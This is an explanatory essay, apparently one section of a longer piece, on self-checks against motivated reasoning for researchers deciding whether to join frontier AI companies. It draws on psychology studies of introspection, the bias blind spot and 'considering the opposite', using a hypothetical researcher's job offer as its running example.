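# Self-checks against rationalizing a decision to work on risky AI

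## The decision and what could distort it

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe work, or consider working, for the companies that build it. Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies pay very well and the work is interesting, so a person with an offer has motives for accepting that are unrelated to whether accepting would do any good. A self-check is a procedure people use to find or reduce bias in their own decisions, such as arguing the other side or imagining the same job at half the pay. Self-checks are a form of what psychologists call debiasing, which covers any method meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. People who turn down or quit such a job can use the same procedures, because wanting to refuse or leave can also bias a decision.

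Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist whose research helped create deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. In an open letter of October 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he wrote that for a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He called this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. He could no longer keep this up after ChatGPT came out.

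Bengio had described these steps in an earlier essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of machines more capable than people, and followed the argument but still felt good about his work. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its performance had impressed him. He lowered his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years.

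Neither account gives money as a motive. Bengio had an interest in protecting work he enjoyed and his view of himself as someone doing good, and he would have missed both by asking himself only whether he would decide the same way without the salary. It is also hard to know how much these motives shaped his old view. In 2019, many researchers thought human-level AI was far away, and a person could have held that view honestly. Bengio is judging his earlier self after changing his mind. He also has a stake in his readers leaving their jobs, because his letter recruits for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. In the earlier essay, he did acknowledge that people on both sides, including himself, may be biased.

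### Motivated reasoning and rationalization

Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting to answer a question correctly and wanting to reach a particular answer. People who want a particular answer search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combine what they find into new theories. They feel objective throughout, and do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know or that they would have recalled something else if they had wanted a different answer.

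Kunda argues, though, that people can't believe whatever they want. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. That fits Bengio's story fairly well. "Decades away" was a respectable reason while the systems were clumsy, but it stopped being one after ChatGPT came out.

Rationalization, a closely related failing, is finding reasons for a conclusion one already wants and believing that those reasons led to it. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a 20-dollar bill in her change instead of a 1-dollar bill. She keeps it, thinking that the seller is a fool if he can't count, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does it. She would have called it wrong if she had seen a stranger do the same.

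Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two questions for telling when this has happened. Would the person have been about as confident without these particular reasons? Would the reasons have looked good enough if the person had not wanted the conclusion? Dana would have found other excuses, and these ones would not have satisfied her without the 20 dollars in her hand. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the questions as symptoms and not as a definition, since even a determined rationalizer sometimes has to give in because they can't find a plausible excuse. People can't rerun their own thinking without the wish, but they can roughly approximate it by imagining a lower salary.

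A rationalized conclusion can still be true. Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, pointed out that the quality of a person's reasons does not determine whether they are rationalizing, since they may have chosen a sound justification because it suited them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also describe people who start out biased, investigate, and happen upon fully adequate grounds, which then become the real basis of their belief. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is an error called the genetic fallacy.

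A self-check tests the reasoning behind a decision, not whether the decision is right. Someone who fails one is probably more confident than their reasons justify, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the main harm of rationalization. The sensible response is to become less confident and reconsider the decision. Simply doing the opposite of what they wanted would be strange, because wanting the job is not evidence for or against taking it.

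### Who faces the choice, and the reasons they give

Fear of catastrophe is common among the safety researchers at these companies. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, and that his former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. People with such fears also join these companies. Joe Carlsmith explained why he did in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). But they may be a minority of all staff. An OpenAI employee, commenting on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI did not take extinction from AI seriously. People who give catastrophe no real probability face a different decision and have much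 less to rationalize.

One reason to join is to have influence from inside. A company at the frontier can set habits that its rivals copy, and its staff have some say in what it does. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic doubting that the world was better off for its existence, yet his *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) credits it with setting precedents on safety and transparency and with delaying its next big training run. It is less clear how much of that influence a new recruit would share. Ivan Vendrov joined in 2022 expecting to help set the company's strategy for putting its models to good use, but found that others had already made most of the decisions, as he recounts in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). Another commenter under the essay on irresponsible companies worried that staff at many different AI companies each believe theirs would use power better than whichever company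 took its place, though they can't all be right.

The companies also have resources that safety research needs, such as the strongest models, a great deal of computing power and colleagues who know how the systems work. Bengio urges people to leave but accepts that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. However, insiders are also pulled towards work that helps the company. The OpenAI employee reported that safety work there gets a large boost if it also improves the models' abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product on sale. Whether access is a good reason to work at a company therefore depends on the project. Some experiments require access to a frontier model's internals, but Benton left to join METR, an organisation that assesses the companies' systems from outside.

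The replaceability argument is the claim that taking the job does little harm because someone else would do the same work. The OpenAI employee said that colleagues justify their work with "if i didn't do it, someone else would". Benton describes a more anxious version, in which safety researchers fear that if they or their company stop, less conscientious people will take their place. The argument draws on a sound idea, counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with a person in the job and what would have happened without them. Estimating that difference requires judging how likely the company is to fill the post and how much work the replacement would do. Suppose that the company would fill the post with probability 0.8 if its first choice refused, and that the first choice would get through 1.1 times as much work as the stand-in. A refusal then removes 1.1 − 0.8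 × 1 = 0.3 of the stand-in's output, on average. To conclude that taking the job does no harm, the argument has to assume that the company would certainly fill the post with somebody just as good.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The company made its offer to the person it thought best, and high salaries suggest that good people are scarce. The same reasoning also applies to benefits. If a replacement would have done the same safety research, taking the job adds less good, just as it adds less harm. Someone who counts the replacement when estimating harm but not when estimating good is picking the calculation that favors taking the job. A person could be as skilled as the next candidate and more careful, but they usually don't know who the next candidate is. Many people also think it wrong to do harmful work even when somebody else would certainly do it, and no estimate answers that objection.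 And if all the staff accept the argument, a company can continue with something they would all prefer it stopped.

The most obvious reason not to join is that most jobs at a frontier company help it build more capable models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Zarkesh, a former insider, thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, though nobody has measured this. The usual reply is that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one, and that some safety roles speed things up very little. Zarkesh noticed that people who rely on this reply have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, because the better they think of them, the harder it is to justify their own acceleration.

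A researcher known for taking the risks seriously also lends the employer some of that reputation. Regulators may worry less about a company that employs such people, and other worried researchers may find it easier to join. Vendrov was leaning towards another offer until an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington trusted him; looking back, Vendrov thinks that was when he decided. A researcher who isn't already well known probably adds little to this effect. Insiders can also use their standing to warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted warnings that, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw.

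Working at an AI company may also change a person. Within weeks of starting at Anthropic, Vendrov had doubts about its research plan, but his colleagues were brilliant and he could not win the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts. Zarkesh wrote that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Neither story proves that the company changed them for the worse. Vendrov warns that he is recalling the intense moments of one junior employee, and losing an argument to well-informed people is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind. Zarkesh spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists, which could also have changed him.

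### Mira's offer

Mira, a hypothetical researcher, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. A frontier company has offered her 550,000 dollars a year plus equity, meaning shares or share options whose value rises and falls with the company's. An independent non-profit that tests AI models has offered her 180,000. The company would pay her 370,000 dollars more a year, or nearly 1.5 million over four years, before counting the equity. The equity may also be worth a lot. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth 1 trillion dollars.

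The frontier job is in safety research, though the results would also help the company sell its models. Within a few days of the offer, Mira has a case for taking it. She argues that she would have access to the best models and a say in how the company uses them, and that if she refuses, the job will go to someone who worries less. All of this might be true, but she came up with it quickly, and she has a conflict of interest, a personal stake that could distort a judgement she is supposed to make on other grounds.

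She also has a personal interest in refusing. Most of her friends work at non-profits and think poorly of people who join the companies, so refusing would keep their good opinion and avoid some awkwardness with them. If she turns the offer down because she thinks safety work inside a company is "just for show", she should ask herself how carefully she examined that claim.

### Three ways a check can work

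Mira can try to change how she reasons by building the case against her preferred option or by judging the argument as though a stranger had made it. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change what she wants to be true. Resolving to be fair is unlikely to be enough. Kunda cites several studies in which urging or paying people to be accurate did not remove the bias, and she argues that trying to be accurate helps only when people have a better way of reasoning available and can recognise it as better. A useful check therefore has to give Mira a better way to reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that counterarguments, other points of view and predictions that could turn out false are most likely to help.

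Mira can also ask people who don't share her wish for the money, such as a critic who reads her reasons or an adviser who gains nothing from either decision. But they may have motives of their own, and that wish could influence whom she asks.

The remaining option is for Mira to change her incentives, for instance by giving up her equity or committing in advance to leave if certain things happen. These checks require sacrifice because they act on the motive directly, and they work better on some motives than others. Mira can give up her shares, but not the pleasure of the work or the wish to think well of herself that Bengio described. Fortune (2026) quoted him making the same point about companies, whose belief that they must stay at the frontier to do any good comes to support a flattering view of themselves.

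How far Mira should rely on any of these depends on what researchers have tried them on. The evidence comes in four grades:

- Tested on real personal decisions. Researchers studied people who faced a choice in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job, and looked at what the procedure did to the choice or to how it turned out.
- Tested with money at stake in experiments. Participants stood to gain or lose real money by what they concluded, so they had a motive to fool themselves, though usually a far smaller one than Mira's.
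- Tested only on judgement tasks. Participants estimated a quantity or weighed evidence about somebody else's affairs, as in a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes. Kunda notes that in experiments of this sort on accuracy, the participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another. Mira does.
- Untested. Nobody has published a trial of the procedure, however sensible it sounds.

An untested check that takes an afternoon may be worth Mira's time anyway. One that would cost her the equity needs more behind it.

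## Why looking inward does not reveal the bias

The easiest check is for Mira to ask herself whether the money is influencing her. She thinks back over the past few days and remembers weighing the research, the models she could use and the people she would work with. She doesn't remember thinking about the $370,000, so she concludes that it played little part. But she would probably remember the same things if the money had decided the matter.

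### The reasons people give for their own choices

In a 1977 experiment described in Emily Pronin's *The Introspection Illusion* (2009), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested how well people can identify the causes of their own opinions. They showed students a video of an instructor with an unfamiliar foreign accent, who gave warm answers in one version and cold answers in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. The students didn't realize that his manner had affected how they heard the accent, and confidently claimed the reverse, that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

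Nisbett and Wilson also asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by four to one, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, an online account of the research. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position had affected the choice, most people looked confused or dismissive.

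The people choosing between identical stockings had to invent a reason for their preference, whereas Mira has plenty of real reasons for hers. The two experiments show that people can miss a cause and confidently name a different one, not that they always do. Still, being more honest with herself may not help Mira. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they push unwelcome thoughts away.

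### Judging others by what they do

Pronin thinks people judge others by their behaviour, which they can see, but judge themselves by their own thoughts and intentions, which feel like direct knowledge. If a bias is unconscious, they don't find it in their thoughts, and they take this as a sign that they are unbiased. Her example closest to Mira's situation is doctors, who receive an average of six gifts a year from drug companies. The gifts influence what doctors prescribe, yet most doctors believe they are immune, probably because they can truthfully say that they want the best for their patients.

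In 2007 Pronin and Kugler gave people a supposed test of social intelligence, told all of them they had done badly, and asked them to think aloud about whether the test was any good. Observers saw each person's score and verdict. The more harshly people judged the test, the more biased the observers thought they were, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been (0.17). In a second experiment, on people's tendency to rate themselves better than average, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.09. Only about 30 people judged themselves in each experiment, so some of the gap could be chance, although it was in the same direction both times.

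Only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness, as they thought aloud, that they might be biased. Half of the observers had access to these thoughts, but Pronin reports that this access made no difference to how biased they judged the test-taker to be. Most of these observers believed the thoughts were genuine but didn't think sincerity showed that the test-taker was unbiased.

Those numbers give a rough idea of how little finding no bias should reassure someone. Suppose biased people notice their bias one time in nine, as 3 in 27 did, and unbiased people never find any. If Mira starts out thinking it 50% likely that the money is biasing her, then looks inward and finds nothing, the probability should fall to (8/9) ÷ (8/9 + 1), or about 47%. Mira might do better than the test-takers, who were thinking about the test and not searching themselves for bias. But even if she would catch a real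 bias half the time, finding nothing should only lower the probability to 33%.

People do treat a feeling as a sign of bias, but they can also attribute it to something else. Pronin and her colleagues asked students at a selective American university about a supposed plan to deduct 20% from the application scores of students from the Northeast. The questionnaire was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been irritating people. Northeasterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who didn't, apparently because they blamed the paper for their annoyance. Mira could just as easily explain away her excitement about the offer by attributing it to the research.

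### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including letting self-interest influence judgements about the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "somewhat", the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. When another class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85. The students admitted to some bias but thought they had less of it than other people.

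Most people who were told about a bias they had just shown did not admit to it. Pronin and colleagues had 91 students rate themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student. These 79 then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% conceded that their ratings were too high, while 63% stood by them and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were no doubt better than average, but it is hard to believe that 79 of the 91 were.

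These were small groups, mostly of students at one university. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the work with students in Hong Kong and more than 900 American adults, and found a blind spot with an effect size of 1.00 (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). Of the 621 people asked whether they had flattered themselves, 18% said yes. The Stanford students had seen themselves as no less prone than their classmates to easily noticed failings such as procrastination, which fitted the idea that the blind spot comes from what introspection misses. But people in the larger samples saw themselves as less prone to these failings too, though the effect was smaller, at 0.34. Some of the blind spot may therefore be ordinary self-flattery.

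Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reported two studies in which people of higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases themselves. AI researchers' high ability therefore gives them no reason to trust their own impression of being fair.

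*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a standard scale. People rate themselves and the average American from 1 to 7 on 14 biases, and their score is the average difference. The scale measures how much less biased people think they are than others, and a person with a high score could in fact be less biased. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) used the same 14 biases with 653 Americans and Canadians and found a blind spot with an effect size of 0.45. Participants rated themselves higher on self-interest than on any other bias, at 4.66, but still rated the average respondent at 5.08. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20), although Scopelliti and colleagues had found no such link with verbal test scores.

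Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot reveals much about self-knowledge. Participants read in the questionnaires that people in general show a bias and are then asked about the average person, so they may be repeating what they just read, which included nothing about them in particular. This would explain why 74% of participants put the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale but only half put themselves there. In a second experiment, with 404 people, Mandel and colleagues asked participants how far they had looked into their own thoughts or considered how people generally behave. The answers explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot.

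This weakens the claim that introspection causes the gap between how people see themselves and others. However, the second experiment relied on participants reporting how they had reached their answers, and Nisbett and Wilson had found such reports unreliable. Whether or not the blind spot is real, Mira could be right about how she compares with other people and still be unable to tell, by looking inward, whether money has swayed her this time.

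### An Anthropic employee on his own equity

When Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, readers of his post discussed whether people who judge the safety of the company's models should hold its shares. An Anthropic employee with equity wrote that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He said that when he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money, he doesn't notice his shares influencing him, and he may never have thought of them then. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect.

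The employee agreed that this was a risk but pointed out that he had given other reasons. He had pledged half of his equity to charity and found the decision easy. If his wealth influenced his decisions, he said, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He accepted that he could be biased because the money for charity depended on Anthropic's success, but his colleagues' shares would fund much the same causes, so he would have 99% of that incentive even if he owned no shares. He thought his judgment was under pressure from his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, his fear of being wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know, and that the equity added very little.

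The reader was right that noticing no bias is weak evidence that there is none. But the objection doesn't show that the equity biases him, and a critic who treats every denial as another symptom could never be proved wrong. The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns behavior that somebody else could check, though it isn't conclusive, since plenty of people who care about money neglect their taxes.

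His ranking of the pressures is harder to assess. Friends and colleagues may well matter more than shares, as he says, but it is also easier to admit to being swayed by friends than by money. When Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, the worse a bias reflected on a person, the more the travellers tended to call themselves less biased than others (a correlation of 0.70). Someone else noted in a reply to Carlsmith's post that social pressure can also push people away from these companies. Mira's friends at non-profits could sway her towards refusing, and she might feel only that she had seen through the company.

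### The claim that the job will change you

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that people who join AI companies are deceiving themselves. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) argued that one person joining a company of a thousand can't influence it and will only be influenced by it. Based on the post, one commenter hypothesized that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their beliefs, and that they overestimate their influence on others while underestimating others' influence on them. The commenter suspected that almost everyone thinks they give more influence than they receive, which can't be true of a whole group.

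It can still be true of some members, such as a company's founders, but a new recruit shouldn't assume it. The hypothesis about money and prestige fits the research on doctors, though nobody in the discussion offered measurements from AI companies. Another commenter under the post wrote that inevitable corruption didn't match their impression of the people involved, and Elmore acknowledged that she had not laid out her evidence. She also told employees that they would never have chosen this route to influence if the companies hadn't already worn down their judgement. That claim can't be tested, because no reply from an employee could count against it.

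According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the woman interviewed there responded publicly to Carlsmith's move with one word, "Sellout", although he had just published a long explanation of his decision. Pronin would expect observers to judge him by the act and give little weight to his stated reasons. Observers can see things the decision-maker misses, but Pronin also notes that people exaggerate bias in others. An observer can infer very little about self-deception from the fact that Carlsmith took the job, because a sincere person and a self-deceived one might both have taken it.

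### What a check has to produce

Looking inward harder could make matters worse. Pronin cites research in which the people most confident of their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women applying to be police chief. She expects that an employer who searches his mind for sexism and finds none will become more confident of his objectivity and keep acting as he did before.

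Learning about the limits of introspection changes what people say about themselves. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article about unconscious influences on behaviour, and afterwards the students rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates. They were more modest but not necessarily less biased, since West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot about their own biases were just as prone to them as people with one. If Mira reads the same article, she may accept that the money could be affecting her without being any closer to knowing whether it is.

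Teachers who grade papers without seeing the names, and orchestras that audition players behind a curtain, prevent bias without anyone having to feel it. People also judge themselves better when they look at what they have done. Students who predicted how long their projects would take were too optimistic because they went by their good intentions. Their predictions were more accurate when researchers told them to focus on how similar work had gone before. Other people can also help. College roommates, for example, predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does.

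A useful check therefore has to give Mira evidence other than her own impression, such as a comparison, a document or another person's verdict. She could start by comparing how she has treated the two offers. Suppose her messages show that she has spoken to five people at the company and one at the non-profit, and has looked for drawbacks only in the lower-paid job. There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps the company's recruiter arranged the calls. But she now has a fact to explain, and a friend could read the same messages and disagree with her.

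Someone deciding whether to work on risky AI should consider how she might be biased before she makes up her mind. In a study by Ehrlinger and colleagues that Pronin describes, students who had made predictions about their own futures were less willing to admit possible bias than students who had only imagined making them.

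## Arguing against one's own decision: considering the opposite and the premortem

Mira can improve on her own impression without asking anybody by writing down specific reasons why she could be wrong. Psychologists have studied two main ways of prompting such reasons, both of which take less than an hour. In considering the opposite, people suppose that a conclusion is false and look for reasons why it might be. In a premortem, they suppose that a decision has already turned out badly and explain how that happened.

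### Considering the opposite

1. Write the conclusion as a sentence that could turn out to be false, and say how likely it is to be true.
2. Suppose that it is false.
3. List two or three specific reasons why it could be. Each should be something that a document or a phone call could confirm or rule out.
4. Find out whether the reasons hold, then write down a new probability.
5. Repeat the exercise for the conclusion that favours the other option.

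Mira writes "Over the next two years I will reduce the risk more at the company than at the non-profit" and puts it at 80%. Supposing this to be false, she lists:

- "The product side has to approve the team's papers, and its last two projects were published only after they had shipped as features."
- "The runner-up for the job is a safety researcher too, and about as good as I am."
- "Most of the experiments I have planned would run on a model that anyone can download."

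She can check the last one in an evening by going through her own plans. If four of her six experiments don't need the company's models, then her main reason for joining, access to those models, is much weaker than she thought, and she might lower her estimate to 60%. An entry like "the company may turn out to be irresponsible" would have been useless, because she already knew it and it gives her nothing to look up.

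She then takes the belief that would justify refusing, that safety work inside a company is just for show. She supposes this is false and writes that the team's findings may have delayed a release last year, and that the non-profit may see each model only days before it goes on sale, too late to change much. She can ask both employers about these possibilities.

### Why being told to be fair does less

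The procedure gets its name from Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the opposite* (1984). They thought that many errors of judgement arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, getting people to think of those possibilities should help more than urging them to be fair.

In their first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read conflicting research on whether it deters murder. People in this position tend to find fault with the research they dislike and accept the rest, so both sides can come away more convinced. Some participants were asked only to weigh the evidence impartially, as a judge or juror would. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. In the second experiment, on first impressions,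 participants had to find out whether someone had a certain personality trait, such as being outgoing. People doing this tend to choose questions that would make almost anyone seem to have the trait.

In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias better than the appeal to fairness did. This was also true when Lord and colleagues didn't tell participants to consider the opposite, but used materials that brought it to mind. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the experimenters, since the appeal to fairness made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted.

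This is probably because people who already believe they are being fair see nothing to change when told to be fair. The question about the opposite result gives them something to do, and they may not like the answer. Suppose Mira has read two accounts by former employees of the company. She thought the favourable one was well informed and dismissed the critical one as a single person's experience, though the favourable one was too. She can ask herself whether she would still have called the favourable account well informed if its writer had described the same months in the same job and concluded that the work was pointless.

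Legal training doesn't make the appeal to fairness work any better. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to argue one side of a real insider-trading case in class. Most had known their side for 40 minutes or less when they predicted who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect.

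### Other alternatives, and anchors

The alternative a person considers doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that merely explaining a possibility made people believe it. They gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, balanced to show no link between taking risks and doing the job well. The students then rated the link on a 13-point scale where 7 meant no link. Those who had first explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters gave an average of 10.12, those who had explained why risk-takers might make worse ones gave 5.87, and those who had explained nothing gave 8.24.

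A second explanation undid this. Students who then explained a different possibility gave average ratings between 8.24 and 8.93, regardless of which two possibilities they explained or in what order. Explaining why there might be no link worked as well as explaining the opposite link. In another experiment, about a football match, even students who explained a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team no longer leaned towards that team in their predictions, though they still remembered more facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, so they imagine further possibilities by themselves. A third experiment suggested that it matters how plausible the alternative seems.

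Mira has been treating this as a choice between two jobs. She could also ask the company for a post on a team that only tests its models, ask the non-profit whether it would pay more, or join the company in a year. Working through one or two of these options might reduce her certainty as much as arguing for the non-profit would. The firefighter results are also a reason to do the exercise for both offers. If she explains only how the company job could be a mistake, she may come to believe it is one merely because she explained how it could be.

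However, these students had no reason to want risk-takers to be good firefighters. The experimenters had created the bias a few minutes earlier, and it was probably easier to remove than a bias that comes from wanting to earn $370,000 a year.

Considering the opposite also helps with anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has already heard, even when that number is a poor guide. In a 2000 study, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. Their estimates moved less towards the figure if they had first listed arguments against it. Mira heard "550,000 dollars" before she had thought about what she needed to earn, and since then 180,000 has felt like a sacrifice. She could list reasons why 550,000 is the wrong starting point, such as that she now lives comfortably on 140,000.

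### A mock lawsuit with something to lose

In the closest test to Mira's situation, people gained by winning and also had a reason to judge accurately. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, put 98 business students into pairs and gave them a lawsuit to settle. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and evidence. A judge had read the same pages and set an award, which the students didn't know.

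Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if they came close. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, making sealed offers every five minutes. Every five minutes without a deal cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the motorcyclist got the judge's award. For instance, if a pair settled on $40,000 after fifteen minutes and $10,000 each in fees, the motorcyclist ended up with $30,000 and the driver with $50,000 of the original $100,000. These sums counted towards the students' grades in a negotiation class. Earlier work with the same case had suggested that cash and grades produced similar results.

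Before making their guesses, half the pairs also read that people in disputes don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and are then surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected. They were asked to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and list them. The other side didn't see the list.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
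| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Motorcyclist's guess minus driver's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

In other words, 9 of the 26 pairs that had not made lists failed to settle, compared with only 1 of the 23 that had. The gap of nearly $22,000 between two people who had read the same file was very large compared with the judge's award of $30,560. Listing weaknesses removed most of it. In the team's earlier research, telling participants about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

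The numbers are small, and the list may not explain the whole result. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, reprint a longer version of the text, in which students also read that motorcyclists' figures were typically $20,000 higher than drivers'. Students could have adjusted their guesses based on that alone, without thinking about their weaknesses. Stark and Milyavsky removed one sentence because it seemed too suggestive, and ran the case again with 468 law students acting as the two sides' lawyers.

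They asked the students what award they expected from the judge and what amount they considered fair. Without the list, the motorcyclist's lawyers expected $8,172 more than the driver's lawyers did, and their idea of a fair amount was $16,351 higher. With the list, the gap in expected awards disappeared, but the gap in what they thought fair was still $15,684. The gap in expected awards was smaller to begin with, so there was less to remove, but the list barely changed the students' sense of fairness.

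Mira's decision involves both kinds of question. She has to predict whether the company would let her publish and how good the runner-up is. She also has to judge how much she may fairly contribute to speeding up AI in return for better safety research, which is closer to the law students' judgment of a fair amount. Her list should help with the predictions. But if it doesn't change her sense of what is acceptable, she can't conclude that the money hasn't influenced it.

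### What happened with people's own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tried the same idea on 481 practising American lawyers. Each lawyer chose a real case that was heading for trial, stated the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and estimated their chance of getting it. A randomly chosen group had to give reasons why they might fail before making the estimate. Once the cases were over, the researchers compared the estimates with the results.

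Lawyers put their chances of reaching their goal at 64.3% on average, whether or not they gave reasons first. Only about 57% reached it. Among lawyers with estimates above 60%, both groups were too optimistic by a similar amount. Giving reasons seemed to help only lawyers who rated their chances below about 45%. In that range, those who hadn't given reasons were too pessimistic, while those who had were about right.

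Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist the exercise more when they have a stake in the outcome, which the business students did not have in a stranger's motorcycle accident. Another possible explanation is that some lawyers put in little effort, since 18 of the 212 who were asked for reasons gave none and many gave only one. Lawyers also think about the weak points of their cases for a living, so the comparison group may already have had the same reasons in mind.

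The first reason the lawyers gave was most often the facts of the case, and next most often unpredictable judges and juries. Only 3.2% began with the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers involved, including their own. Mira also left herself out of her first list. She wrote down the product side, the runner-up and the experiments, but not that she finds it hard to disagree with people she admires, or that she has never turned down a manager's request. She should make sure at least one entry is about herself.

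Two other studies fall between the mock lawsuit and the real cases. *Can you trust your lawyer's call* (Jeklic, 2023) studied 166 legal advisers and found that those on the claimant's side expected awards 69% higher than those on the defendant's side. Jeklic tried warning them about the bias, having them take the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate on the assumption that the first was wrong. These methods reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. In the other study, which Stark and Milyavsky cite, Stephen Hoch (1985) had business students predict how many job offers they would receive and when, and found that thinking of reasons to the contrary made them less overconfident. The predictions were about the students' own lives, and they surely hoped for good news, but they were predicting what employers would do, while Mira has to decide what to do herself.

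This research gives Mira a reason to make the list, but making it doesn't show that she isn't rationalizing. The list may not change how confident she feels, but she can use it to decide what to ask the company, and the answers don't depend on what she wants.

### How many reasons to ask for

Listing ten counterarguments to one's own decision can work less well than listing three. People judge a case partly by how easily the reasons come to mind, and the tenth reason rarely comes easily. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that this difficulty can reverse the effect of the exercise.

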